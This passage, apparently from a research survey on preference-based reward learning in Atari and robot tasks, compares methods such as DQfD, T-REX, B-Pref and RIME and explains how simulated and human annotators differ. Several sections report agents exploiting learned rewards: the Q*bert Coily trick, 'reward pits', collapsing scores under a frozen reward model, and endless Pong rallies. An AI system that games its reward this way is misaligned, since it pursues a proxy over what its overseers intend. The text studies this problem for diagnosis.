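Comparisons are useful only if the clips differ in ways that matter. In Montezuma's Revenge a beginner almost never scores, so nearly every pair of early clips is tied at zero, and the annotator cannot describe the key or the ladder that the agent has yet to reach. Ibarz and colleagues therefore started their agents with demonstrations. They kept six of the seven earlier games, dropped Space Invaders because they had no recordings of it, and added three games that are hard to explore: H.E.R.O., Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye.

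The agent uses deep Q-learning from demonstrations (DQfD), which Hester and colleagues had developed for ordinary rewards. DQfD adds a term to DQN's training loss that pushes the estimated value of the expert's action above that of every other action by a fixed margin, here 1. Suppose the expert jumped, and the network's estimates are 2.3 for jumping and 1.8 for walking left. The gap of 0.5 falls short of the margin by 0.5, so that shortfall counts as a loss and training widens the gap. The term applies only to the expert's recorded moves, which stay in the agent's memory throughout training, while the agent's own old experience gradually drops out.

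The agent first learns from the recordings alone. It then plays, and the annotator labels 500 pairs of clips from that play. The reward model trains on these labels, and the agent learns from the recordings again, this time with learned rewards attached. The main part of the run has 500 rounds of 100,000 steps each. The reward model stays fixed during each round and trains on the enlarged set of labels at the end. When people did the labeling, they labeled the new clips about every six hours, or once every 12 rounds.

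The full schedule has 6,800 labels, which cover at most 340,000 of the 50 million steps, or 0.68%. At the 750 labels per hour that the researchers assume, labeling would take about nine hours. They also tried 3,400, 1,700 and 1,133 labels. In some runs, a program added 1,000 more by pairing each of the agent's early clips with a random clip from the recordings of the expert and marking the expert's clip as better.

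The recordings typically halved the human time needed to reach a given score. Without them, agents made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, however many labels they received. In Q\*bert, agents with recordings and the smallest number of labels outscored agents with the full 6,800 labels and no recordings. A fifth of the recordings, typically a single game, was enough for a significant improvement. The five recorded games of Montezuma's Revenge total only 20 minutes of play.

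In Enduro, the demonstrations held the agents back because the expert was not very good at the game. The agents soon drove better than the recordings, but the margin term kept pulling them back toward the expert's choices. When Ibarz and colleagues gradually phased that term out, scores rose in Enduro but fell in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. The automatic labels also had mixed effects, helping in the three exploration games and doing harm in Breakout.

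Agents trained with preference labels outperformed pure imitation in almost every game, and about 1,000 comparisons were enough to do so in seven of the nine. The main exception was Private Eye, where the agent trained with preference labels did much worse than an imitator unless the automatic labels were also included.

The next table compares DQfD agents trained on the true reward with agents that had recordings, 6,800 simulated labels and the automatic labels. It also includes the expert's average score for reference.

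| Game | Expert | Learned reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 16,204 | 4,100 | 5,170 |
| Breakout | 38 | 85 | 310 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| H.E.R.O. | 71,023 | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 11 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Q\*bert | 89,210 | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 500 | 12,400 |

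Agents trained on the true reward scored higher than those trained on the learned reward in seven games. The random agent of Bellemare and colleagues scored 435 points in Beam Rider, 712 in H.E.R.O. and 108 in Seaquest. On a scale where those scores are 0% and the true-reward agent's scores are 100%, the learned-reward agent reached about 77% in Beam Rider, 33% in H.E.R.O. and 3% in Seaquest.

Ibarz and colleagues warn that the table "does not compare like with like", because the DQfD agent received the true reward at every step while the other agent received feedback on less than 1% of its experience. They argue that a fair comparison would show the DQfD agent the reward in only 1% of its steps, and that it would then play very badly, but they don't report that experiment. Their objection is reasonable if the aim is to compare how well the two methods use information. But an experimenter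 who wants to know how much performance is lost when no written reward exists needs a comparison with the full-reward agent, which the table provides.

In Seaquest, the player's submarine has to surface regularly for air, and the agent never learned to do this. Ibarz and colleagues attribute this to the removal of episode ends. Running out of air ends the game and brings a small penalty, but the next game starts immediately and the agent can go on shooting, so the time saved by staying down outweighs the penalty. Removing episode ends to keep information from leaking therefore changed the task. The comparisons also failed to convey how much more valuable it is to bring a full load of divers to the surface than to shoot a few enemies. It is difficult to tell from the scores how much each problem contributed to the gap between 500 and 12,400.

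The two games where the agent with the learned reward scored higher also don't show that the learned reward was better. In Private Eye, the expert scored well above both agents, so the advantage may come from automatic labels that kept the agent close to the expert's play. In Pong, A2C and DQN both came within two points of a perfect game without demonstrations, so the unusual result is the low score of 11 by the agent with the true reward.

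### Learning from ranked games

Both of these methods need an annotator throughout training. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) uses feedback collected only once, before the agent starts training. Its method, T-REX, fits a reward model to a set of complete games ranked from worst to best, then trains an agent on that model. Even when all the games are poor, the ranking is meant to show what makes some better than others, so an agent that goes further in the same direction can outperform the best of them.

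The reward model uses the same Bradley-Terry formula and cross-entropy loss as before. Twelve ranked games give only 12 × 11 / 2 = 66 pairs, so Brown and colleagues cut 6,000 pairs of excerpts from them, each 50 to 100 observations long, and gave each excerpt the rank of the game it came from. Some of these labels are wrong, because a lower-ranked game can contain stretches of better play. They also made sure the excerpt from the better game never started earlier than the one from the worse game. This encourages a reward that rises as a game goes on, which suits Breakout, where the wall slowly disappears.

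They hid more of the screen than the earlier teams had. Besides the score and the number of lives, they hid the oxygen meter and diver count in Seaquest, the inventory in H.E.R.O. and half the dashboard in Enduro. If the score had been visible, the network could have compared whole games just by the number of digits in it.

The 12 games in each set came from agents at an early stage of training, and the true score determined the ranking. The new agent then trained on the learned reward for 50 million frames with PPO. The table includes behavioral cloning from observation, an imitation method given the same 12 games.

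| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 568 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 13 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 8 |
| H.E.R.O. | 13,235 | 0 | 2,167 |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | −21 |
| Q\*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 150 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 0 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 88 |

T-REX beat its best demonstration in seven of the eight games, and in four of them it more than doubled the demonstration's score. These figures are for the best of three training runs, so a typical run would score lower. Even so, an agent that only copied the demonstrations could not have produced gaps as large as those in Breakout and Enduro.

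Brown and colleagues also checked the reward models directly by running them over recorded games that were much better than the demonstrations. In Beam Rider, Breakout, Enduro, Seaquest and Space Invaders, the predicted total kept rising with the true one. In Pong, the model gave higher totals to long games without a clear winner. They attributed this to overfitting, but it may also have contributed that they passed every prediction through a function that outputs a number between 0 and 1, so each additional step of play added to the total.

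Q\*bert has by far the most impressive score in the table, but its reward model failed this check. The agent had found a trick that appeared in none of the demonstrations: it could lure an enemy called Coily into jumping off the pyramid, and repeat this indefinitely. A high game score is thus weaker evidence for a learned reward than it appears, since an agent can stumble on points that the reward model did not properly capture.

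T-REX had mixed results when trained on recordings of human beginners. It clearly beat the best beginner in Q\*bert, Space Invaders and Video Pinball, but it scored 0 in Montezuma's Revenge, where the best beginner scored 2,600, and 551 in Ms. Pac-Man, where the best beginner scored 1,360. Those two games, like H.E.R.O., involve navigating a maze while pursuing several goals. When the original demonstrations were ranked by paid workers instead of by true score, T-REX still beat the best demonstration in five of the eight games.

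Brown and colleagues compare their method, T-REX, with that of Ibarz and colleagues, whose demonstrations were on average 38 times better. T-REX nevertheless scored higher in Breakout, Q\*bert and Seaquest. Brown and colleagues contrast their 66 comparisons with 3,400 labels for the earlier method, but the scores they quote for it come from runs with 6,800 labels. Comparing 66 with either number exaggerates how much human effort T-REX saves, because its comparisons are between complete games, while each label compares two clips of less than two seconds. The two methods also used different learning algorithms.

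The reward model in T-REX is not corrected once the agent starts training. This is convenient, but Ibarz and colleagues found that agents trained on a frozen reward model sometimes learned to exploit its errors. In Pong, gathering all the comparisons at the start had already led to the endless rallies described earlier.

### Which pairs to show the annotator

To make better use of scarce labels, Christiano and colleagues tried to ask about the most informative pairs. They drew ten times as many candidate pairs as they needed and kept those on which their three reward models disagreed most, but in some tasks this did worse than choosing at random. Ibarz and colleagues saw no benefit from this method and went back to random selection, which also let them update the reward model faster.

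Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *OPRIDE*, offer an explanation. Reward models can disagree strongly about situations that no good player would ever get into, and settling those disagreements does not improve the agent. Their method looks for disagreement about long-term value instead. It trains a value function $V$ for each reward model and picks the two recordings, $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$, with the largest value of

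$$\big| \big(V_i(\tau_1) - V_j(\tau_1)\big) - \big(V_i(\tau_2) - V_j(\tau_2)\big) \big|.$$

Suppose one function values the two recordings at 8 and 3, and the other values them at 4 and 7. The first function's value is 4 higher for the first recording and 4 lower for the second, so the result is |4 − (−4)| = 8. The question is worth asking because the functions disagree about which recording is better. If the first function's values were 8 and 7 and the second's were 4 and 3, the result would be 0. The functions would still differ by 4 on each recording, but both would rate the first recording better by 1, so asking the annotator would not help choose between them.

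Yang and colleagues' main experiments use simulated robots and mazes, with just ten comparisons per task. In a test on seven robot-arm tasks that varied only how the pairs were chosen, the average score was 58 for random pairs, 57 for pairs on which the reward models disagreed and 83 for the new method. The result for disagreement matches what the Atari teams had found. But they trained their agents only on a fixed collection of recordings, so the test does not show that the new method would do as well on Atari, where the agent produces new clips as it learns.

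Earlier research had found that agents trained on fixed recordings sometimes perform well even when the rewards are wrong, which can make a good final score misleading, so Yang and colleagues repeated some tasks with deliberately wrong rewards. In a task called "push", the agent scored 57.5 with a reward of zero at every step and 59.1 with the learned reward. In "soccer", it scored 44.0 with the true reward's sign reversed and 45.4 with the learned reward. The learned reward was clearly better in most of the other tasks, including "sweep", where the agent scored 78.5 with it and 29.0 with zero reward. In the Atari experiments with demonstrations, the imitation baseline similarly showed how well an agent could score without a learned reward.

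## Simulated annotators in place of people

A program with access to the game score supplied most of the preference labels in the Atari experiments. Christiano and colleagues call such a program a synthetic oracle, and some later papers call it a scripted teacher.

### The rule and what it leaves out

The simulated annotator adds up the true reward over each clip and prefers the clip with the larger total. If the totals are equal, it declares a tie. With $R(\sigma)$ for the total reward of clip $\sigma$, the label is

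$$y = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } R(\sigma^1) > R(\sigma^2), \\ 0.5 & \text{if } R(\sigma^1) = R(\sigma^2), \\ 0 & \text{if } R(\sigma^1) < R(\sigma^2). \end{cases}$$

In Frostbite, a clip in which the player lands on three white floes totals 30 and one in which the player catches a fish totals 200, so the program picks the fish clip. In the Atari experiments, the program also applied the end-of-game penalty, except in Pong.

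The label shows which clip earned more but not how much more. As Ibarz and colleagues point out, comparing 10 points with 11 gives the same label as comparing 10 with 100. The reward model can learn how far apart 11 and 100 are only if it happens to see pairs with amounts in between.

Short clips can make it impossible to learn how much one reward is worth relative to another. Suppose a clip of Frostbite has room for at most four landings on ice floes, worth 10 points each. A fish worth 200 points beats four landings, but so would a fish worth 50. The labels would be the same in both cases, so a reward model that valued a fish at five landings instead of 20 could fit every label. Over a whole game, an agent trained on that model would choose ten landings, worth 100 points, over a fish worth 200.

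Reward clipping could remove even more information. Christiano and colleagues list clipping among their standard Atari settings but don't say whether the simulated annotator compared clipped rewards. If it did, a fish and a single floe would have counted equally in its comparisons.

Games with rare rewards produce many ties because most clips contain no points. If 5% of clips contain a reward, two random clips will both lack one about 90% of the time. Christiano and colleagues report that ties were fairly common in some of their games but never a large majority, and that the ties still helped the reward model. Ibarz and colleagues, who added harder games, had a high proportion of ties in Private Eye and Montezuma's Revenge.

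Enduro has the opposite problem. Points accumulate continuously at a rate that depends on the car's speed, so two nearly identical clips can differ by a single point. The program then labels one clip as better, where a person would probably see a tie. The reward model of Ibarz and colleagues did not learn many of these fine distinctions, and its training loss stayed at more than four times the theoretical minimum. But it learned the large differences, such as the points lost in a crash, and the agent played well.

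### What the program saves

Ibarz and colleagues tested three set-ups that used preference labels: one without the expert's recordings, one with them, and one that also added automatic labels. They tried each set-up with 6,800, 3,400, 1,700 and 1,133 labels, in nine games, with three runs of every combination. The total is

$$(6800 + 3400 + 1700 + 1133) \times 3 \times 9 \times 3 = 1{,}055{,}673.$$

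At 750 labels an hour, people would have needed about 1,400 hours to do the labeling, or 35 weeks of full-time work for one person. This doesn't count the runs with deliberately wrong labels or those with only a fifth of the recordings. The wages would have been around $10,000 on Christiano and colleagues' minimum-wage estimate, which is modest for a large laboratory.

Delay is probably the greater obstacle. Simulated labels were ready as soon as a round of 100,000 steps ended, while human annotators labeled new clips about every six hours, or every 12 rounds. At that pace, a full run of 500 rounds takes more than ten days, and the agent may play for 1.2 million steps before the reward model receives any labels for its latest behavior. Comparisons between simulated and human annotators therefore reflect the simulated annotator's advantages in both speed and accuracy.

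People also work irregularly. In one of the robotics experiments by Christiano and colleagues, a contractor did not follow the usual labeling schedule, and the agent's progress became uneven. In two other tasks, a co-author did the labeling because time was short.

Simulated annotators take no human time, so researchers can repeat a run to see how much of a result was luck. They can also run ablation studies, which remove parts of a method one at a time to find out which ones matter. Christiano and colleagues tried six changes, such as training one reward model instead of three and removing the penalty on large network weights.

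Four of the changes kept the usual comparisons, and each was run three times on each of the seven Atari games, for a total of 84 runs. At about five hours of labeling per run, people would have spent around 420 hours on a study meant only to explain the main result. A fifth change trained the reward model on exact total rewards, which would have been impossible with human annotators because nobody can watch a clip and state its exact reward every time.

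### Wrong labels on purpose

Experimenters can also make a simulated annotator give wrong answers at any rate they choose. Ibarz and colleagues observed mistakes in 5% to 10% of their human labels, then trained agents with simulated labels at several error rates. Errors in that range had little effect in most games but seriously harmed performance in Montezuma's Revenge. This may be because few pairs of clips in that game contain any points, so each informative label matters more. All the agents also learned from the expert's recordings, which may have limited the damage in other games.

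The reward model's correction for random answers allows for 5% of answers to be wrong, and the observed error rate is at least that high. Ibarz and colleagues don't explain how they identified mistakes. If they counted every label that contradicted the score, some of the "mistakes" may have been deliberate choices by annotators who valued something other than the score.

### How people's labels compared

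In the Atari experiments of Christiano and colleagues, agents trained on human labels usually did about as well as agents trained on the same number of simulated labels, or slightly worse. Agents trained on 5,500 human labels often matched agents trained on 40% fewer simulated labels, or about 3,300. In the robotics tasks, a human label was typically 50% to 100% as useful as a simulated one.

The paper suggests three reasons for the difference on Atari: people made errors, contractors labeling the same run may have applied different standards, and contractors worked at an uneven pace, which could have concentrated the labels on similar situations.

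The exceptions were Enduro and Q\*bert. In Enduro, people gave credit for partial progress, which made their labels more useful than the program's. In Q\*bert, the agent with human labels never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing to watch.

Ibarz and colleagues, by contrast, found that human labels gave better results than simulated ones only in Beam Rider. They gave similar results in most games and clearly worse ones in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. The earlier human advantage in Enduro had disappeared, possibly because the new agents started from an expert's recordings and needed less help with passing cars.

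Each team did only one run with human labels per game and label schedule, so neither list of exceptions is very reliable. Breakout is especially uncertain because its scores depend heavily on whether the agent happens to discover how to tunnel behind the wall.

The reasons for the differences are better supported, because Ibarz and colleagues examined the labels and the reward models as well as the scores. In Montezuma's Revenge, the annotator penalized dying, which the game score does not, and this made the agent passive. In Pong and Breakout, the annotators cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring. As a result, the agent could sometimes gain by letting the ball drop and getting an easy hit after the restart.

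The instructions may be partly responsible. Christiano and colleagues told their contractors that getting shot in Beam Rider or Space Invaders is "very bad" and that a clip showing the agent's death is definitely bad. For Breakout, they mentioned hitting the ball before they mentioned breaking the blocks. Ibarz and colleagues based their instructions on these. If they kept the wording, annotators who punished deaths and rewarded hits were following the instructions.

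People may reward steps toward a goal as well as the goal itself, which researchers call reward shaping. For example, Christiano and colleagues asked people to prefer clips in which Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, stood upright, and the human labels led to significantly better results than simulated ones. The true reward already included a bonus for staying upright, but that bonus was less useful than the human judgments.

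Shaping was less successful in games that require exploration. Ibarz and colleagues found that the annotator preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a particular direction. These labels created "reward pits" that trapped the agent in repetitive, useless behavior instead of encouraging it to explore. For example, if an annotator prefers clips of the character walking toward a ladder, the reward model may reward the walk, and the agent can collect that reward repeatedly by turning back and reapproaching the ladder. A simulated annotator that follows the game score would give no credit for the walk, so it could not create this trap.

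### Simulating human faults

A method that works with perfect labels may fail with the labels people give. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) introduced simulated annotators with typical human faults, so that researchers could test for this without hiring anyone. For each pair of clips, a simulated annotator goes through up to four steps.

It first skips the pair if both clips earn less than a threshold $\delta_{\text{skip}}$, as a person might refuse to choose between two bad clips. It then declares a tie if the two totals differ by less than another threshold, $\delta_{\text{equal}}$. Otherwise it prefers clip 1 with probability

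$$P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{\exp\left(\beta \sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{H-t} r^1_t\right)}{\exp\left(\beta \sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{H-t} r^1_t\right) + \exp\left(\beta \sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{H-t} r^2_t\right)},$$

where $H$ is the number of steps in a clip. In the last step, it reverses its answer with probability $\varepsilon$.

The constant $\beta$ controls how reliably the annotator picks the better clip. At $\beta = 0$ the annotator chooses at random, and as $\beta$ grows it approaches the perfect annotator. The factor $\gamma$ makes the annotator short-sighted by giving more weight to the end of the clip, which people may remember best. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps before the end counts for 35% of its value, and a reward in the first step of a 50-step clip counts for less than 1%.

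The benchmark uses six annotators. Five of them have one fault each, so that researchers can measure the effect of each fault separately.

| Annotator | Setting | Behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | $\beta \to \infty$, $\gamma = 1$, $\varepsilon = 0$ | always prefers the larger total |
| Noisy | $\beta = 1$ | errs more often when the totals are close |
| Mistaken | $\varepsilon = 0.1$ | reverses one answer in ten |
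| Short-sighted | $\gamma = 0.9$ | judges mainly by the end of the clip |
| Skipping | $\delta_{\text{skip}} > 0$ | discards pairs in which both clips are poor |
| Indifferent | $\delta_{\text{equal}} > 0$ | treats nearly equal clips as tied |

Because rewards are larger in some tasks than in others, Lee and colleagues set the two thresholds to a tenth of what the agent currently earns in an average clip:

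$$\delta = 0.1 \times \frac{H}{T} \times R_{\text{avg}}$$

Here $T$ is the length of an episode and $R_{\text{avg}}$ is the agent's average return. An agent that averages 600 over 1,000 steps earns 30 in a typical 50-step clip, so the threshold is 3, and clips with returns of 29 and 31 would tie. The threshold rises as the agent improves, so a clip that meets it early in training may later count as too poor to compare.

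The tests use four simulated robot tasks, not Atari games. In two of them a robot walks, and in the other two a robot arm presses a button or sweeps an object. The agent receives measurements of the robot's body and surroundings instead of images, and it earns reward continually rather than at rare moments. Lee and colleagues chose these conditions so that problems of vision and exploration would not affect the results, but both account for a large part of Atari's difficulty.

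The researchers compared two algorithms with ten runs each. PrefPPO is an updated version of the method of Christiano and colleagues. PEBBLE first has the agent try varied behavior without feedback, so that the earliest clips differ enough to be worth comparing. It also recalculates the rewards for all stored experience whenever the reward model changes. For the walking tasks, the researchers divided each agent's return by that of an agent trained on the true reward. For the robot arm, they measured the success rate.

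PEBBLE did better than PrefPPO on most tasks. Both algorithms performed fairly well with the perfect, skipping and indifferent annotators, but often did poorly with the noisy and mistaken ones. For the four-legged walking robot, the skipping and indifferent annotators gave better results than the perfect annotator. Forcing an annotator to choose between nearly equal clips may produce labels of little use, as it did in Enduro.

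Lee and colleagues also tried the correction for random answers that both Atari teams built into their reward models. In a test on a walking robot with 10% of the labels reversed, it helped only marginally. Wrong labels therefore seem to do more harm here than in the Atari experiments, where error rates of up to 10% rarely mattered. The two studies used different tasks and learning algorithms, and only the Atari agents learned from an expert's recordings, so it is hard to tell which difference was responsible.

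Results also differ across the studies on how to choose which pairs to label. For the four-legged robot, choosing pairs for which the reward model's predictions were uncertain worked better than choosing at random, even though it produced more ties. Neither Atari team saw a consistent benefit from a similar method. Findings from simulated annotators can evidently depend on the task, even when no human behavior is involved.

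### Moving the faulty annotators to Atari

These annotators would need some adjustment before they could label Atari games, because the same setting can make an annotator very unreliable in one game and nearly perfect in another. With $\beta = 1$, the noisy annotator would prefer a clip with a won point in Pong (+1) to an uneventful rally (0) only 73% of the time. In Frostbite, it would prefer a clip with one extra floe (+10) 99.995% of the time.

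The adjustable thresholds would fail in Pong while the agent was losing. Its average return would be negative, which would make $\delta$ negative. The absolute difference between two totals cannot be less than a negative number, so the indifferent annotator would never declare a tie.

Even the perfect annotator, under the basic rule that Lee and colleagues give, picks the second clip when two clips have equal total reward. This hardly matters for robots, because exact ties are rare when rewards vary continuously. In Montezuma's Revenge, however, the rule would produce a meaningless preference for almost every pair of clips without reward.

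### Methods that look for wrong labels

Later researchers have used the mistaken annotator to develop methods that tolerate errors. Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RIME*, chose it because it had been the most damaging of the faulty annotators. Their method compares each label with the reward model's own prediction. For a clear preference, the measure of disagreement is

$$D = -\ln p,$$

where $p$ is the probability that the reward model gave to the annotator's choice. If $p$ is 0.7, $D$ is 0.36, and if $p$ is 0.02, $D$ is 3.9. Labels with a $D$ below a lower threshold go into the training set as they are. Labels above an upper threshold go in reversed, and the method leaves out those in between.

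The lower threshold includes an allowance that shrinks over time, so the method more readily accepts labels that conflict with the reward model's predictions early in training. At that stage, the agent keeps reaching new situations, where the reward model may fail to predict a correct label. The reward model also needs a reasonable starting point, because a poor one would lead the method to reject good labels and train on the rest. Cheng and colleagues therefore train it before any labels arrive to predict how unusual each situation is.

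They report that their method clearly outperforms earlier ones on simulated robots when some of the labels are wrong. Their annotator makes random errors, so this is useful evidence about errors of that kind. But if an annotator consistently punished deaths, those labels could strongly disagree with the predictions of a reward model that had not yet learned about deaths. The method might then discard or reverse sincere judgments, and a test with randomly reversed labels would not reveal this.

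### The objection that people disagree with the program

Kim, Park and colleagues (2023) argue in *Preference Transformer* that results from simulated annotators can mislead. They themselves labeled three-second clips of simulated robots and compared their labels with those of a program that followed each task's reward. They describe the disagreement rate as "quite high" in every task.

In one pair of clips, a four-legged robot was trying to reach a goal in a maze. The program chose the clip in which the robot was closer to the goal but had flipped over. The human annotator chose the other clip. The human choice seems better, because a robot on its back is unlikely to get any farther.

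It is not entirely clear from the example what the program was measuring. The paper describes the reward in the maze task as zero unless the robot is very near the goal. If the program used that reward, distance to the goal should not have affected most comparisons. Because the program's rule has no option for a tie, many of its answers would have been arbitrary choices between two clips with zero reward, which would explain part of the disagreement.

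Kim and colleagues also trained agents on both kinds of labels, using three types of reward model. The standard model scores each moment separately. The second uses an LSTM, a network with a memory of earlier moments. The third, their own, uses a transformer, which also takes earlier moments into account and learns to weight some more than others. The table shows average scores over four datasets for each group of tasks. Scores for the robot arm are success rates in percent. For the other groups, 0 is the score of random play and 100 that of an expert.

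| Tasks | Standard, program | Standard, people | LSTM, program | LSTM, people | Transformer, program | Transformer, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 26 | 20 | 39 | 24 | 50 | 49 |
| Walking and hopping | 80 | 62 | 86 | 71 | 80 | 84 |
| Robot arm | 77 | 73 | 73 | 69 | 78 | 75 |

In the walking and hopping tasks, the LSTM model scores highest with the program's labels, but the transformer leads it by 13 points with people's labels. A researcher who chose a reward model using simulated labels would have picked the wrong one for use with people. In the other two groups of tasks, the order is the same for both kinds of labels. The reversal is not certain, because scores in the hopping tasks varied greatly from run to run. In one hopping task, the transformer averaged 39 with the program's labels, and the standard deviation was 29.

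The labelers also had written instructions that differed from the reward. They were told to mark down a maze robot that had fallen over, even if it was closer to the goal, and a walking robot that slipped or used only one leg, even if it had traveled farther. Much of the disagreement may therefore come from differences between the written instructions and the reward function, as it may have on Atari. Kim and colleagues nevertheless judged every agent in the table by the original reward.

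An, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling*, also question the assumption behind the usual reward model that people judge a clip by adding up the reward at every moment. People may instead concentrate on one part and ignore the rest. The paper avoids this problem by training the policy directly on preferences, without a reward model. It also leaves out the maze task because of a "crucial bug" in the software, which makes the maze scores in the table less trustworthy, although the program's labels and people's labels were both tested on the same task.

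A more basic limit than the rate of disagreement is that the simulated annotator adds up the reward over the clip, which is exactly what the reward model assumes people do. An experiment with such labels therefore cannot show whether people actually do this. The short-sighted annotator of Lee and colleagues is a partial exception, since it weights moments unequally.

### What a simulated annotator can test

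Researchers usually defend simulated annotators by saying that they are testing the learning algorithm and making no claim about people. Lee and colleagues point out that researchers have no access to the reward function in a person's head. With a simulated annotator, they know what the labels were meant to convey, so a poor result with perfect labels cannot be due to annotator error.

Simulated annotators are useful for finding faults, because a method that cannot recover a reward from thousands of perfect labels is unlikely to succeed with labels that contain human errors. There are exceptions, because people's labels can contain useful information that the score lacks. Results on Enduro, Beam Rider and the Ant robot were all better with human labels than with simulated ones, so the result with perfect labels is not an upper limit.

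The defense is weaker when researchers use simulated labels to decide which method would work best with people. All six annotators in the benchmark base their preferences on the true reward, though they sometimes judge it badly. None of them punishes deaths or rewards a harmless touch of the ball, and departures from the true reward like these explain much of what went wrong with human labels on Atari.

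An experimenter could simulate those differences too. The program could compare clips by the game score minus a penalty for each lost life, while the experimenter still evaluated the agent on the score alone. The simulated annotator's objective would then differ from the score used for evaluation by a known amount. The Atari experiments already do this on a small scale with their penalty for a finished game.

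Researchers can also develop a method with simulated labels and then check the final version with people. Ibarz and colleagues did this for one of their set-ups, using two of the four label schedules. They ran each game once per schedule, so the check needed at most about 92,000 human labels, or 122 hours of work, less than a tenth of what the simulated experiments would have required from people.

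## What the withheld score shows about a learned reward

An agent trained on a learned reward may score badly in the game for any of the four reasons that Ibarz and colleagues name: the reward model fits poorly, the optimization is poor, the labels are wrong, or the annotator wants something other than a high game score. Researchers can't identify the cause from the low score alone, so they need further comparisons.

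### Separating the four causes

An experimenter who knows the score can choose where the agent's reward comes from, and each choice rules out some of the causes.

| Source of the agent's reward | Agent optimizes badly | Reward model fits badly | Labels are wrong | Annotator has another aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | possible | – | – | – |
| Simulated labels | possible | possible | – | – |
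| Simulated labels with deliberate errors | possible | possible | possible | – |
| Human labels | possible | possible | possible | possible |

The difference in score between one row and the next is a rough estimate of how much the added cause lowers the score. In H.E.R.O., for example, the agent with simulated labels reached only a third of the score of the agent with the true reward, so most of the score was lost without any human error. In Montezuma's Revenge, where deliberate errors seriously hurt performance, Ibarz and colleagues attribute the poor result with human labels partly to mistakes and partly to the annotator's dislike of deaths.

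These subtractions are only approximate, because the deliberate errors were random and people's errors may follow a pattern. A learned reward can also be easier or harder to maximize than the true one, so the second row may differ from the first even if the reward model is good. The list also leaves out changes the experimenters make to the game, such as removing episode ends, which kept the Seaquest agent underwater.

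Ibarz and colleagues checked the reward model's fit by comparing its training loss with the lowest loss possible with those labels. The loss on a tie is at least ln 2, about 0.69, because the best possible prediction for it is 50%. If 80% of the labels are ties, the average loss cannot fall below 0.55. In Beam Rider, Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the loss stayed fairly close to this minimum. In H.E.R.O., Q\*bert and Seaquest, it was 50% to 100% above the minimum.

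In Enduro the loss was more than four times the minimum, but this probably exaggerates the problem. Both Atari teams capped every prediction at 95% to allow for mistakes, so the loss on even a clear label is at least 0.05. If only 5% of labels were ties, the theoretical minimum would be 0.035, but a capped reward model could not get below 0.083, which is 2.4 times that minimum. The Enduro agent also played well, so the loss is a poor guide to the value of a learned reward.

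### Plotting learned reward against true reward

A more direct check is to add up the true and learned rewards over the same stretch of play. Ibarz and colleagues stopped training an agent and its reward model, then let the agent play. They plotted the two totals against each other, with one point for each stretch of 25 agent steps, and then did the same for stretches of 1,000 steps, or just over a minute.

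Comparisons do not determine the scale of the learned reward or an added constant, so the best a reward model can do is

$$\hat r_t = a\,r_t + b$$

at every step, with $a$ greater than 0. Over $k$ steps, the totals then satisfy

$$\sum_t \hat r_t = a \sum_t r_t + kb.$$

Since $k$ is the same for every point in a plot, all the points fall on one straight line with slope $a$. Any rising line therefore counts as full agreement, however steep. A rising curve means the model ranks stretches correctly but gets the relative sizes of their rewards wrong. For example, a Frostbite model that valued a fish at five ice floes instead of 20 would place a stretch with one fish (200 points) only slightly above a stretch with four ice floes (40 points). A shapeless cloud of points means the two rewards are unrelated.

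With simulated labels, the learned reward followed the true one reasonably well in most games, especially over 1,000 steps. In Enduro it did so with human labels too. In Q\*bert, where the player changes the color of tiles by hopping on them, the model trained on human labels missed small differences over 25 steps, such as whether the agent had covered one tile or two. Over 1,000 steps this hardly mattered, and both models agreed well with the score. H.E.R.O. showed a similar pattern. In Montezuma's Revenge, only the model trained on simulated labels succeeded. Human labels also produced poorly aligned models in Breakout and Pong.

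Timing errors help explain why agreement looks better over longer stretches of play. Suppose a model gives the right reward but always ten steps too early. If play is cut into stretches of 25 steps, the reward lands in the wrong stretch 40% of the time, compared with 1% for stretches of 1,000 steps. But an agent acts step by step, and Ibarz and colleagues point out that it can exploit badly timed rewards in some games. Good agreement over a minute of play is therefore weaker evidence than it seems.

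The plots show the reward model from the most successful run with simulated labels and from the only run with human labels, which favors the simulated labels. Ibarz and colleagues conclude from the plots that they can rule out a badly fitting reward model as the cause of poor scores in most games. The plots include only situations the trained agent visited, so the conclusion holds only for those. Their next experiment revealed errors in the reward model in other situations.

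### Training a new agent on a frozen reward model

Ibarz and colleagues took the reward model from the best run with the full 6,800 labels, froze it, and trained a new agent on it for 50 million steps. The new agent did not do significantly better than the first one in any of the nine games, even though the first had to learn from a reward model that was still improving. In H.E.R.O., Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agent did much worse.

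The published curves for these three games show the learned reward rising during training while the game score collapses. The new agent therefore did learn, becoming very good at maximizing the learned reward through behavior that earned few points. The withheld score exposed this, since an experimenter who saw only the learned reward would have concluded that training was going well.

A reward model that has already produced a good agent can fail with another because its labels cover only what the first agent did. The new agent starts over with different random choices and may reach situations that no labeled clip shows. If the model predicts a high reward in one of them, nothing discourages the agent from staying there. The three games in which performance collapsed are also the ones Ibarz and colleagues chose for being hard to explore. In two of them, most pairs of clips were ties, which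 gave the reward model little information.

### Early labels and the endless rally in Pong

A similar problem arose in Pong, where the agent played endless rallies when Christiano and colleagues gathered all their labels at the start of training. They attribute this to the change in the agent's behavior during training. An untrained agent loses nearly every rally, so early clips show many lost points and hardly any won ones. The reward model learns that losing a point is bad but has little chance to learn that winning one is good.

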